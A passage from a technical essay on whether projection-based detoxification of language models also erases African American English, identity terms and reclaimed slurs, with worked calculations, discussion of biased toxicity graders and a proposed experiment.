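where the second coordinate now stands for dialect. Removing one direction spares AAE, and removing two deletes whatever distinguishes it from WAE. Swapping the labels back would change nothing, because neither text is toxic and the pair should not be in the data at all. The pairs that Uppaal and colleagues used, which continue Wikipedia sentences, probably contain few like this. The risk is greater for a developer who selects pairs from social media with a biased classifier.

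GLOSS would avoid some of this damage. Its bad-word list would keep it from removing a direction that consisted almost entirely of dialect or group mentions, unless the list itself contained those words. The mixed direction (0.938, 0.347) would probably pass, because most of its top words would be abusive. Since the list can only accept or reject a whole direction, GLOSS would then remove the group component along with the rest.

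### Why a probe uses features it does not need

Lee and colleagues' probe is a trained classifier, so its direction depends on which features it learns to use in training. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use group mentions even when abuse alone is enough to sort the comments correctly.

Their proof makes the probe's task as easy as possible. They assume that the concept and the other features occupy separate coordinates of the activation, and that the concept's coordinates alone can separate the two labels perfectly. They also assume that the language model stays fixed and that training maximises the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the closest training examples. Finally, they assume that the other features are spuriously correlated with the labels of those closest examples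 and also separate them. Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the other features.

Using group mentions can widen a probe's margin even when abuse alone separates the comments. Let the first coordinate again stand for abuse and the second for a group mention, and suppose that the comments closest to the boundary are a mildly abusive one at (1, 0.5) and a harmless one at (−1, −0.5). A probe that uses only abuse points along (1, 0) and puts both at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Tilting it to (0.894, 0.447) increases the distance to 1.118. A more abusive comment without the mention, at (3, −0.5), moves closer to the boundary but remains 2.46 away, so it does not limit the margin. Training to maximize the margin therefore selects the tilted probe. Projecting out its direction would remove 20% of the squared length of a harmless mention.

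Kumar and colleagues then show that projecting out such a probe once mixes the two kinds of feature, and that further projections cannot undo the damage. In their example, a classifier predicts people's professions without using any information about gender. After one projection meant to remove gender, it can make opposite predictions for two people with the same profession but different genders. The harmless mention in the worked example acquired its negative component through the same kind of mixing.

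They also tested repeated projection on a synthetic task and on real text, including tweets. The projections removed more useful information as the correlation between the concept and the main task grew stronger, until the classifier did no better than chance. Even when the original classifier did not use the unwanted concept, projection either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy.

The theorem applies best to methods that remove a probe's direction, though toxicity probes do not meet all its conditions. Lee and colleagues' probe had an accuracy of 94%, so it did not separate the labels perfectly. This probably makes the probe rely more on correlated features, since they can improve its accuracy when abuse alone is not enough to classify every comment. Lee and colleagues also subtract a fixed amount of the direction instead of projecting it out. If the direction is tilted toward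 group mentions, this would push every activation away from them, including activations that contained no mention.

The theorem applies to ProFS only indirectly, through the probe that guided PPLM. PPLM could raise the toxicity score through any feature with a positive weight in the probe, so the probe's spurious features could have become real differences between the texts. The most drastic result, in which projection destroys all useful information, required many rounds of projection on classifiers. ProFS removes a few directions once, from a model that generates text, so there is little reason to expect that much damage.

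### Rare words and common styles

AurA and Linear-AcT treat each neuron separately instead of training a probe, so the theorem does not cover them. The same labels can still affect how they change a neuron that responds to a harmless feature, though the size of the effect depends on the method.

An idealised neuron could output 1 for any comment containing the word "gay" and 0 otherwise. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the word appeared in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of non-toxic ones, assuming that 9.6% of all comments were toxic. The word's presence therefore multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 13, so the neuron's output would help a probe predict toxicity.

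AurA would barely dampen this neuron. For a neuron that only switches on or off, the fraction of output that AurA keeps simplifies to 1 minus the difference between how often the neuron switches on in toxic and in non-toxic text. Here that is 1 − (0.03 − 0.0023), or about 97%. The word is strong evidence of toxicity when it appears, but it appears too rarely to make the neuron a good detector of toxic comments. A neuron that responded to informal style, and switched on in 60% of toxic and 30% of non-toxic comments, would keep only 70% of its output. By this calculation, AurA would dampen a neuron for a widespread style of writing more than one for a rare identity term.

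Linear-AcT, which matches a neuron's toxic values to its non-toxic ones, could do the reverse. Fitting its formula to the same "gay" neuron gives a multiplier of 0.0023/0.03, so at full strength the neuron would keep only about 8% of its output. Real neurons are less simple, and Rodríguez and colleagues include a safeguard that might prevent this. They fit the formula to averages over all the tokens in a sentence, and when suppressing a concept they don't change values outside the range of those averages. A neuron that responds sharply to one word may exceed that range and be left unedited. The contrast between 97% and 8% still shows that knowing a classifier's bias is not enough to predict what an edit based on its labels will remove.

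### Informal and gendered words in toxic directions

The calculations show what could happen, but the words that published toxic directions promote are evidence of what did happen. Most are swear words and insults, but some are merely informal. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the second direction that Uppaal and colleagues found promotes "really" and "kinda" alongside swear words. On a different sample of 500 texts, it also promotes "somebody". Duan and colleagues found "kinda" and "gotta" among the top words of the strongest direction in layer 21 of Qwen3-0.6B, and one of the toxic vectors stored in that model promotes "kinda" and "really".

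These words probably reflect a difference in style between the two groups of texts. The non-toxic halves of Lee and colleagues' pairs often read like encyclopedia entries or news reports, while one of the toxic halves describes something as "pretty damn funny". According to the captions in Uppaal and colleagues' paper, however, the directions came from RealToxicityPrompts samples, not from those pairs. If so, the toxicity labels came from Perspective's scores. With either dataset, the toxic texts seem to have been more casual than the non-toxic ones, and the method could not separate casual style from toxicity.

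Speakers of AAE have reason to worry about this, because much of the AAE that researchers study comes from informal tweets. But "kinda", "gotta" and "really" are common in all casual English, and the published lists contain no distinctive feature of AAE, such as the habitual "be". The pattern is also inconsistent. In layer 16 of GPT-2, the words listed for the second direction include "stupid" and several swear words, but no other informal words.

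Two other lists concern groups more directly. Lee and colleagues extracted a direction from GPT-2's toxic vectors that promotes "girlfriends" along with words for women's bodies. They call it "particularly gendered" and attribute this to their dataset and the language model. In Uppaal and colleagues' second sample, the fourth direction in layer 14 promotes "religions" and "ideologies". ProFS removes only two directions from GPT-2, so it leaves this one, but a similar direction could be among the ten it removes from a larger model.

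A word's presence on such a list does not prove that the edit erases it, because a model can usually still produce the word through the attention components, the unedited layers or other directions in the edited layers. Showing erasure would require comparing the probabilities that the original and edited models give to "kinda" in harmless sentences where it belongs. Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues report such a comparison.

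### Dialect as a direction

An edit can remove dialect by projection only if the model represents dialect along some direction. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found strong evidence that current models do. Yang gave nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families the same reasoning problems in AAE and in standard American English, and trained a linear classifier to identify the dialect from each model's activations just before it answered. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time for every model.

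Yang repeated the test with every word split into single characters to check whether the models distinguished the dialects only by how their tokenizers split unfamiliar spellings. Accuracy fell to 86% for the smallest Gemma model but stayed above 94% for the other eight, so most of the dialect information does not depend on the usual way of splitting words.

This shows that a projection could remove dialect information, but not that projecting out toxicity would do so. That depends on the angle between the two directions, which Yang did not measure. Directions in a large model can easily be unrelated. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so projecting out one would remove about 0.02% of the other's squared length. The toxicity and dialect directions are not random, and correlations in the training data give some reason to expect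 them to overlap, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of that overlap.

Measuring the angle would take little work, since there are public collections of parallel texts in the two dialects and Uppaal and colleagues have released their code. The result would need careful interpretation, because Kumar and colleagues' argument applies equally to dialect and toxicity probes. A probe that identifies AAE almost perfectly may rely partly on something correlated with it, such as text length.

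Even a small overlap could matter. Yang compared standard English texts with altered versions, including dialect rewrites, translations and texts with random typing errors. Dialect rewrites changed the last layer's activations less than almost any other alteration. Yet on the reasoning problems, the AAE versions lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while the typing errors and translations lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. The size of an activation change is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls.

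## Whether slurs can be removed without removing their reclaimed use

An edit could in principle make a model less likely to write "idiot" without affecting "gay", because the insult and the identity term are different words. A reclaimed slur is the same word in both its abusive and harmless uses. HateCheck, a public test suite, contains the hateful sentence "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights". The rest of the sentence is enough to distinguish the two uses in this pair, but in many others a reader has to know who is speaking.

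Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether people judge a slur harmful. They took 109 tweets by people whose Twitter profiles listed non-binary pronouns, blanked out the slur in each, and filled the blank with each of eight slurs for LGBTQ people, including "queer" and "dyke". Transgender and non-binary annotators judged every sentence twice, once as if the author belonged to the group that the slur names and once as if the author did not. The annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when they assumed the author was a member of the group, and 82.4% when they assumed the author was not.

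The team's instructions explain some of that gap, because nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to outsiders. Annotators still called some insider sentences harmful, mostly those that used the slur to label somebody else.

### How classifiers score reclaimed slurs

Drag performers often trade insults to show affection, which linguists call "mock impoliteness" and see as a way of coping with hostility. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by former contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* and by prominent white nationalists. *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression* (Sulmicelli, 2023) reports that, across about 114,000 tweets, the toxicity levels of the drag queens' accounts ranged from about 17% to 38%, and those of the white nationalists from 21% to 29%. Some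 drag queens therefore scored higher than every white nationalist, and others scored lower than all of them.

The comparison combines over-flagging with missed toxicity, because white nationalists can demean people in polite language, which classifiers tend to miss. Scores for single words isolate the over-flagging better. Perspective scored "gay" at 76%, "lesbian" at 61% and "queer" at 51%, compared with 83% for "sissy" and 98% for "bitch". Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then, so today's scores may differ.

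HateCheck tests reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues report that its developers ran four systems on it in 2021, two of them commercial. The systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs, and the commercial ones did worst. But all four classified harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the systems had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity.

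However, inoffensive swearing can still be scored as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that profanity accounted for 82% of a sample of comments that Perspective scored as toxic but human raters did not. One began "Damn cultural colloquialisms". This is compatible with the HateCheck results because HateCheck tests for hate, whereas toxicity scores also count rudeness. A developer who relies on toxicity scores may therefore suppress friendly swearing as well as reclaimed slurs.

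Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models on their own sentences. In 464 of these, the annotators agreed that the wording itself suggested an insider. The published precision and recall imply that only 15 of the 464 were harmful. Detoxify caught nine of the 15 but flagged a little under half of the harmless sentences. Perspective caught seven and flagged just under a fifth of the harmless sentences, while GPT-3.5 caught 14 but flagged more than half.

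These numbers exaggerate the difference between Detoxify and Perspective. The team had picked tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic, so Detoxify was likely to do badly. The language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral) are also old. But the 2025 audit described earlier found that five commercial moderation services also over-flagged reclaimed slurs.

The language models' harm scores depended far more on the particular slur than the annotators' judgements did. When Dorn and colleagues gave the models no information about the author, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

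### What a fixed edit does to a word with two uses

ProFS and GLOSS edit a model's weights once, so the same projection applies to a threat and to a joke between friends. A short calculation shows when such an edit can still affect the two differently.

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of that word's vector, w, with the final activation. If a feed-forward block adds a vector o to the activation, it adds w·o to the word's score. Projecting out a toxic direction v lowers the score by

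(w·v)(o·v)

This ignores normalisation and the effect of later layers on the block's output. The first factor measures how strongly v promotes the word. Only the second, which measures how far the block's output extends along v, depends on the context. The edit can therefore preserve the reclaimed use only if the block's output already extends less far along v in friendly contexts.

Suppose a slur's vector is (2, 2), where the first coordinate is the toxic direction and the second stands for affection among insiders. The block outputs (3, 0) in a hostile text and (0, 3) in a friendly one, and each adds 6 to the slur's score. Projecting out the first coordinate cuts the hostile contribution to 0 and leaves the friendly one at 6, which is the ideal result. But if the block outputs (3, 0) in both texts, both contributions fall to 0. If it outputs (1, 2) in the friendly text, that contribution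 falls from 6 to 4, which makes the slur about seven times less likely relative to words whose scores stay the same.

Projection can also make a slur slightly more likely. Duan and colleagues found that toxic vectors with a negative coefficient promote harmless fragments such as "pedia" and "response". In formal text, a block that writes negatively along v may be lowering the slur's score, and projection would remove that component.

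GPT-style models generate text from left to right, so only the words before a slur can affect whether the model produces it. One of Dorn and colleagues' sentences says that not all members of a group, named by a slur, write code, and continues "some of us are actually really dumb". The word "us" identifies the speaker as an insider, but it comes after the slur. In "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", the word "another" comes before the slur and suggests that the speaker is an insider.

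Nobody appears to have measured whether the layers that ProFS and GLOSS edit represent hostile and reclaimed uses of slurs differently. The three language models in Dorn and colleagues' test mostly ignored signs that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, though worked examples helped two of them. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the distinction is missing from a model's activations, because the model may represent it and fail to use it.

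Even if the model represents hostile and reclaimed uses of a slur differently, a direction computed from matched pairs may not keep them separate. A toxic text with a slur will usually be paired with a text without one, so the difference between their activations reflects both the slur and the hostility. Projecting out that direction would then also remove part of the activation for a harmless use of the slur, as with the group mentions in the earlier worked example.

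None of the top words that Duan and colleagues list for the toxic directions in GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B is a racial or anti-gay slur. Such slurs might therefore be largely unaffected by an edit along these directions, which would preserve their reclaimed use but also leave the model able to write them as abuse. The lists include "b*tch", which many drag queens use affectionately, so that use seems at greater risk.

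A slur's absence from the lists is weak evidence of safety. The lists show only about five to fifteen entries per direction from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and a slur could rank just below the last entry shown. Models also split many rare words into pieces, and a piece of a slur may be hard to recognise in a list.

### Word lists as crude classifiers

A list of bad words is a toxicity classifier that checks only whether a word is present. In 2017, Twitter blocked searches for words such as "gay" and "bisexual" because it used a list of terms that often appeared alongside adult content. Sulmicelli recounts that the company later admitted the list was out of date and wrongly included words that people mostly use in other contexts.

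GLOSS uses a word list to choose among candidate directions. Duan and colleagues credit the list to the RealToxicityPrompts paper, which used a public list of about 400 entries called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Most entries concern sex, but it also includes swear words, racial slurs and "twink", a word gay men use for a slim young man.

Google's researchers used the same public list to build C4, discarding every web page that contained a listed word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that this filter discarded 42% of the pages they classified as AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on discarded pages. They read samples of pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian"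 and found that 36% of the "gay" sample and 22% of the "lesbian" sample were neither offensive nor sexual.

The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the team used Blodgett's statistical model to identify AAE, and it is unreliable on web pages. The figures for "gay" and "lesbian" do not depend on that model, and they show that the filter removed harmless pages.

C4 discarded any page with even one listed word, while GLOSS counts a direction as toxic only if it promotes several. But GLOSS still can't distinguish friendly directions from hostile ones by counting listed words. Suppose a model represents banter among drag queens with a direction whose top ten words include "honey", "girl" and "queen" along with four listed words. At the threshold in the earlier example, GLOSS would count that direction as toxic. It could then remove the friendly use of those words even though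 the model represented that use separately from abuse.

Filtering the training data could make the problem worse. A model learns to distinguish hostile from reclaimed uses of a slur by seeing examples of both. If a word-list filter removes every page containing the slur, the model sees few reclaimed uses and is less likely to represent them separately. Any later projection would then be more likely to remove both uses. This follows from the calculation above, but confirming it would take an experiment with models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

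### Producing, quoting, discussing and understanding a slur

A model that no longer writes a slur may still represent its meaning. The way ProFS and GLOSS work gives this some support, because both edit the output of feed-forward blocks but not the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. When a user writes a slur, its vector still enters the model, and the attention components can still pass its information on.

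The edit affects how the model reads to some extent, because the prompt also passes through the edited blocks. These blocks may help the model work out whether a slur is hostile, and some of that information may lie along the toxic direction. If so, the model could recognise the word but misjudge the situation, for example by missing that a user is describing harassment. There is little evidence either way. In Uppaal and colleagues' test, the edited Mistral model explained why the n-word can offend, so it evidently retained some knowledge of the word. But the request said that such words can be harmful, so the model did not have to work out from context whether a use was hostile.

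Some kinds of writing about a slur need the word more than others. A model can discuss the history of a slur with a substitute such as "the n-word", but quoting is harder without the word itself. In one tweet that Dorn and colleagues collected, the author reports that a homeless man called them a slur, and a model helping to write a complaint about such an incident may need the exact word. A translator or someone transcribing an interview would have the same need. In dialogue between friends who use a reclaimed slur, a substitute would sound absurd.

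Dorn and colleagues' annotators drew similar distinctions. They were less likely to judge an outsider's use of a slur harmful when the speaker was recalling an incident, quoting someone, opposing abuse, or discussing the word or the group's identity, though they were also more often unsure about these cases. An edit that suppresses a slur everywhere would therefore prevent some uses that members of the targeted group accept even from outsiders.

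The projection can separate a quoted slur from an attack only if the model represents them differently. Quotation marks and phrases such as "he called me" come before the slur, so these cues are available when the model predicts it. But because the quoted word is still an insult, the model may predict it with the same toxic direction that it uses when it produces abuse itself. In the GLOSS examples, edited models turned an account of sexual assault into one of theft, which shows that removing harmful content can also change what a report of harm says.

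### Whose voice a model writes in

Some people would accept a model that never writes a slur. A slur sent to the wrong person can hurt, and a model usually can't verify who is reading. Communities also disagree about which words they have reclaimed. "Queer" is widely accepted, while "dyke" remains taboo for many. Of the four annotators who told Dorn and colleagues about themselves, all identified with "queer", but only two with "dyke". There is no rule for how many members of a group must accept a word before a developer can treat it as reclaimed.

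The annotators' judgments offer some support for this position. They judged most of the sentences harmful when they came from an outsider, even though insiders had written the originals. A chatbot speaking for itself belongs to none of the groups these slurs target, so it is closer to an outsider than to an insider. If it avoids these slurs in its own voice, it follows a norm many outsiders already observe.

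Others regard the loss as silencing. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) says that moderation systems that mistake empowering language for abuse are "silencing the voices of those they aim to protect". Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) reports that GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, counts the suppression of legitimate speech among the harms of AI. In Emory University's *Is AI Censoring Us?*, a researcher who studied LGBTQ Twitter users warns that a platform cannot be a "global town square" if only some voices are heard.

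Much of this criticism concerns the moderation of people's own posts. A platform that deletes a post stops its author from speaking there, whereas a person can still type a word that a language model won't produce. The two cases are more alike when someone asks the model to polish a speech for a Pride march or continue a story about their own friends, because that person is still the speaker. If the model replaces the reclaimed word or changes the subject, it alters that person's message.

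Sulmicelli notes that missed abuse can silence people too, because those it targets may stop taking part. Minorities therefore have an interest in protection both from abuse and from wrongful removal of their own speech, and members of the same group may weigh the two differently. A developer could respect both interests by having the model avoid slurs in its own replies but keep them when reproducing a user's text. Projection alone cannot implement that policy, because the same edited weights produce both kinds of output.

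## Whether the usual tests would detect the loss

In Duan and colleagues' comparison of four models, the projection methods ProFS and GLOSS cut toxicity by roughly a third to a half, and perplexity rose by only about 5% to 20%. An edit could achieve such scores and still leave a model much worse at African American English (AAE) or at writing about gay people, because the usual tests contain little of either.

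Both Uppaal and colleagues and Duan and colleagues test toxicity with the prompts most likely to provoke abuse, so their toxicity tests don't cover what the model writes after an ordinary request, such as one for a story about a gay couple.

### Perplexity on Wikipedia and general benchmarks

Uppaal and colleagues measure perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles and the kind of text that ProFS is least likely to damage. WikiText-2 also supplied the non-toxic side of the ProFS pairs, either directly or through GPT-2's continuations. ProFS deletes what the toxic texts contain and the Wikipedia-style texts lack. Wikipedia articles contain little of that material almost by construction, so perplexity on them should barely change. Centring further limits the damage by shielding the average of the non-toxic vectors from the edit.

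One of the best results for GLOSS is that projecting out random directions raised perplexity on Wikipedia text more than projecting out the toxic ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Wikipedia contains hardly any abuse, casual style or AAE, so we would expect the same result whether the toxic subspace carried only abuse or also carried casual style and some features of AAE.

A more varied test collection would help only if researchers reported each kind of text separately. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a collection are in AAE, and an edit doubles perplexity on those tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss per token rises by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, so overall perplexity rises by 0.7%. Even a tenfold increase on the AAE tokens would raise overall perplexity by only 2.3%. Both figures are well below the 9% by which ProFS raised GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text,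 which Uppaal and colleagues considered acceptable.

Some studies also measure fluency by the perplexity a larger language model assigns to the edited model's output, with lower perplexity counted as more fluent. This can favour a model that has stopped writing in AAE if the grading model assigns lower perplexity to standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets cut in two. All six gave a lower perplexity to a second half in standard English than to one in AAE, even when the first half was in AAE.

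In the general benchmarks, the model only chooses among given answers and never has to write a story or continue a conversation in a dialect. A model that had stopped mentioning gay people could therefore still get every question right.

In the same 2026 study, the team used difference in means on 7,000 pairs to find a direction from standard English towards AAE, and added it at four layers. After a context in AAE, the models then chose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed by at most 2.5 points. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% in five of the six models and by 19% in the sixth. A developer who looked only at those scores would have missed a large change in how the models handled dialect, and might also miss an edit that pushed a model away from AAE, though the study did not test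 this.

### Circular evaluation

The toxicity score has a different problem, because the classifier that computes it may make the same errors that shaped the edit. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of classifier errors from two of the Detoxify models. The one trained to reduce unintended bias gave "You're white" a score of 0.25 and "You're black" a score of 0.89. It also gave "I can't forget you" 0.02 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.53, while the other model gave the same two sentences 0.03 and 0.76.

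These sentences were hand-picked, but tweets containing expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech also scored higher than tweets without any. The dictionary is imprecise, since even the average mainstream tweet contained about one of its expressions. The size of the bias also depended on the kind of text, and Detoxify's bias was negligible in automatic captions from YouTube film reviews.

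A biased grader can rank the worse of two edits higher. Suppose a grader scores a model's continuations for toxicity, giving abuse 0.9, harmless mentions of a minority group 0.8, and everything else 0.05. An unbiased grader would give the harmless mentions 0.05. Edit A removes more of the abuse and keeps the mentions, while edit B removes less of the abuse and all of the mentions. Edit A is better, but the biased grader can give edit B a lower average toxicity score.

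| | Abusive | Harmless mentions | Other harmless | Biased grader's average | Fair grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.380 | 0.305 |
| Edit A | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.210 | 0.135 |
| Edit B | 15 | 0 | 85 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

The biased grader ranks edit B first, although it leaves more abuse and has silenced the group.

The effect is probably too small to explain most of the published reductions. If harmless continuations about Black people scored 0.89 and their replacements 0.01, an edit would have to replace 29% of all outputs this way to account for GLOSS's entire reduction on Qwen3-14B (from 0.469 to 0.214). But GLOSS beat ProFS on that model by only 0.013, and replacing 1.5% of outputs would produce a difference that size. Over-flagging could therefore decide which method looks better, and researchers who tune an edit to get the lowest score could choose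 the one that removes harmless speech more often.

In their 2026 review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop they call circular evaluation, in which researchers label data with Perspective, train models on the labels, and then grade the models with Perspective again. Of these papers, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. If a model learns from the labels to avoid harmless speech about a group, the avoidance counts as success in the evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues argue this from the literature and did not measure how much the loop distorts results.

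Replacing Perspective with Detoxify, as ProFS and GLOSS do, only partly removes the circularity, because Detoxify was also trained on labels from Jigsaw's raters. Hartmann and colleagues note that a classifier's agreement with labels from its own annotation scheme shows that it follows the scheme, not that the scheme measures toxicity well. The same caution applies to an edited model's score.

The prompts also depend on Perspective, because RealToxicityPrompts used its scores to choose 25,000 sentences from each of four ranges, from harmless to very toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the sentences in February 2023 and found only 5,228 still in the top range. Its table lists 21,744 toxic prompts before rescoring and 11,676 after, a fall of 46%, slightly less than the 49% the paper reports.

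The new scores also changed how models ranked on toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. The share of outputs labelled toxic changed for only 13 models, but this produced 24 changes of rank. The top of the ranking hardly changed, but one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

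Rescoring also changed how detoxification methods compared with each other. UDDIA, a 2022 method, had a published average worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% after rescoring. Scores for other methods fell too, and UDDIA now looked worse relative to them, while further training on non-toxic text looked better. These changes came entirely from the grader, since the texts were identical both times.

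Pozzobon and colleagues did not break their results down by dialect or social group, so the results can't show whether the newer version of Perspective API treats minority speech more fairly. They show that a toxicity score depends on the classifier as well as the model, and that the ranking of methods can also depend on the classifier. Using a fixed version of Detoxify avoids silent updates but keeps that version's biases.

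### Why a small overlap is weak reassurance

A developer might instead check whether the model's toxic direction overlaps with a direction for AAE or for gay people. Even a very small overlap would be weak evidence that removing the toxic direction is safe, because similarity between directions poorly predicts what an edit does.

The best evidence for this comes from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). The team defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative, and used difference in means to find a direction for each in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. About 50 directions per model reliably changed the intended behaviour. The team steered along each of these at five strengths, and another language model scored every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

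Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other in between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. Cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several alternative similarity measures explained 23%.

Part of the reason is that two traits can affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two directions a developer edits, so it can't correctly predict the sign of both effects in these pairs.

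Ong and colleagues tested steering, and projection may disrupt the model less because it removes only what is already in the activation. But later layers process the changed activation, and they may amplify a small difference or compensate for it. A developer cannot predict which will happen from the overlap at one layer.

It is also unclear which overlap to measure. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that three models spread information about race and ethnicity over many internal units, which also represent places, languages and cultures. In clinical notes, a probe trained on explicit mentions of Black patients yielded a direction that promotes words such as "African" and "black", while a probe trained on indirect clues yielded one that promotes "Haiti" and "Caribbean". A toxic direction could be at right angles to one of these and still overlap with the other.

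Some of the units also combine identity terms with offensive ones. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "African" and "Afro" together with outdated and often offensive words for Black people. Weakening this neuron's output to suppress the offensive words could also weaken the neutral ones. Hu and colleagues did not test a detoxification method, so this is only a possibility.

### Direct tests of edited models

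Searches of the preprint literature have found no study that detoxifies a model by projection, or by steering along a fixed direction, and then measures how well the model handles harmless AAE or identity terms, or which topics it still covers. Such a study may be unpublished, or published under an unexpected description. For now, there is only indirect evidence on whether projection removes or spares minority speech.

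The 2021 perplexity measurements for PPLM remain the closest substitute. *Leashing the Inner Demons*, by Xu and colleagues, comes closest to testing topic coverage. In that study, the model mentioned minority groups less often with PPLM, but it also became much more repetitive. On story prompts, PPLM lowered a text diversity score from 54 to 13, while the team's own method raised it to 83. A repetitive model will probably mention fewer groups of any kind, so the difference may have little to do with the toxicity labels.

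Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) introduced UDDIA, the method whose scores changed so much after rescoring, in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*. It adjusts constants that the model adds to its activations, using PPLM's toxicity classifier as a guide. They developed it partly because detoxification alone can increase social bias. In their comparison, DExperts reduced toxicity the most but widened the gap in how favourably the model wrote about different groups, so a low toxicity score doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Measuring that gap can still miss a loss of speech, because a model could write equally favourably about two groups and hardly ever mention one of them.

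Developers of newer methods know about the risk. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) detoxifies models with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can often interpret. The paper warns in its ethics statement that such tools can "suppress legitimate discourse" and that toxicity detectors reflect their annotators' assumptions.

### An experiment that would measure the loss

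A decisive experiment would hold the model and editing method fixed and vary only the toxicity labels. ProFS applied to Mistral 7B would be a natural choice because the code is public and there are published results to compare against.

Swapping the labels within a pair has almost no effect on ProFS, so each classifier would have to choose which texts enter the pairs. Each could pick the 500 comments it scores as most toxic from the same pool, and match each comment with the most similar one it scores as harmless. Perspective, Detoxify, HateBERT and the Dolma classifier would each produce one set of pairs. People who know AAE and the relevant communities would produce another set as a benchmark. The researchers would then edit a fresh copy of the model with each set and compare what each copy lost.

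| Question | Test material | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model still predict AAE? | Harmless tweets in AAE and their standard-English translations | Rise in perplexity on each |
| Does it still write about minority groups? | Ordinary requests for stories, advice and conversation | How often it mentions each group, and whether it stays on topic |
| Does it still allow reclaimed slurs? | Harmless and abusive sentences with the same slur | Fall in the slur's probability in each |
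| Has the abuse gone? | Prompts that provoke open and implicit abuse | Ratings by people, including members of the groups targeted |

For dialect, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides a suitable set of 17,479 AAE tweets, each with a machine translation into standard English. Three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. Some tweets contain slurs and swearing, so people would have to select the harmless ones. A classifier could discard the tweets that an edited model handles worst, as probably happened in the 2021 study.

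The key figure for dialect is how much more perplexity rises on AAE than on standard English:

extra loss = ln(AAE after / AAE before) − ln(standard after / standard before)

If an edit raised perplexity from 120 to 150 on AAE and from 25 to 26 on standard English, log perplexity would rise by 0.223 and 0.039, so the extra loss on AAE would be 0.184. That means perplexity would have risen about 20% more on AAE than general damage to the model's English would explain. Tests of identity terms should likewise include a comparison group, such as straight couples when the test is about gay couples, and indirect references such as place names.

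The edits should also remove about the same amount of abuse. Otherwise, labels that produced a weak edit would appear to protect minority speech. The researchers could adjust the number of directions for each set of labels until human raters found equally little abuse in the outputs, and then compare the losses.

Every edit also needs a control that projects out the same number of random directions in the same layers, repeated perhaps 20 times to show how much the results vary by chance. Duan and colleagues ran such a control but reported only its effects on toxicity and general ability. Ten random directions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.24% of an activation's squared length, while ten toxic ones may contain far more, so a second control should use random directions chosen to remove as much of the activations as the toxic ones do. A third could use directions from pairs of casual and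 formal texts that are all harmless, to show how much of the damage comes from deleting casual style.

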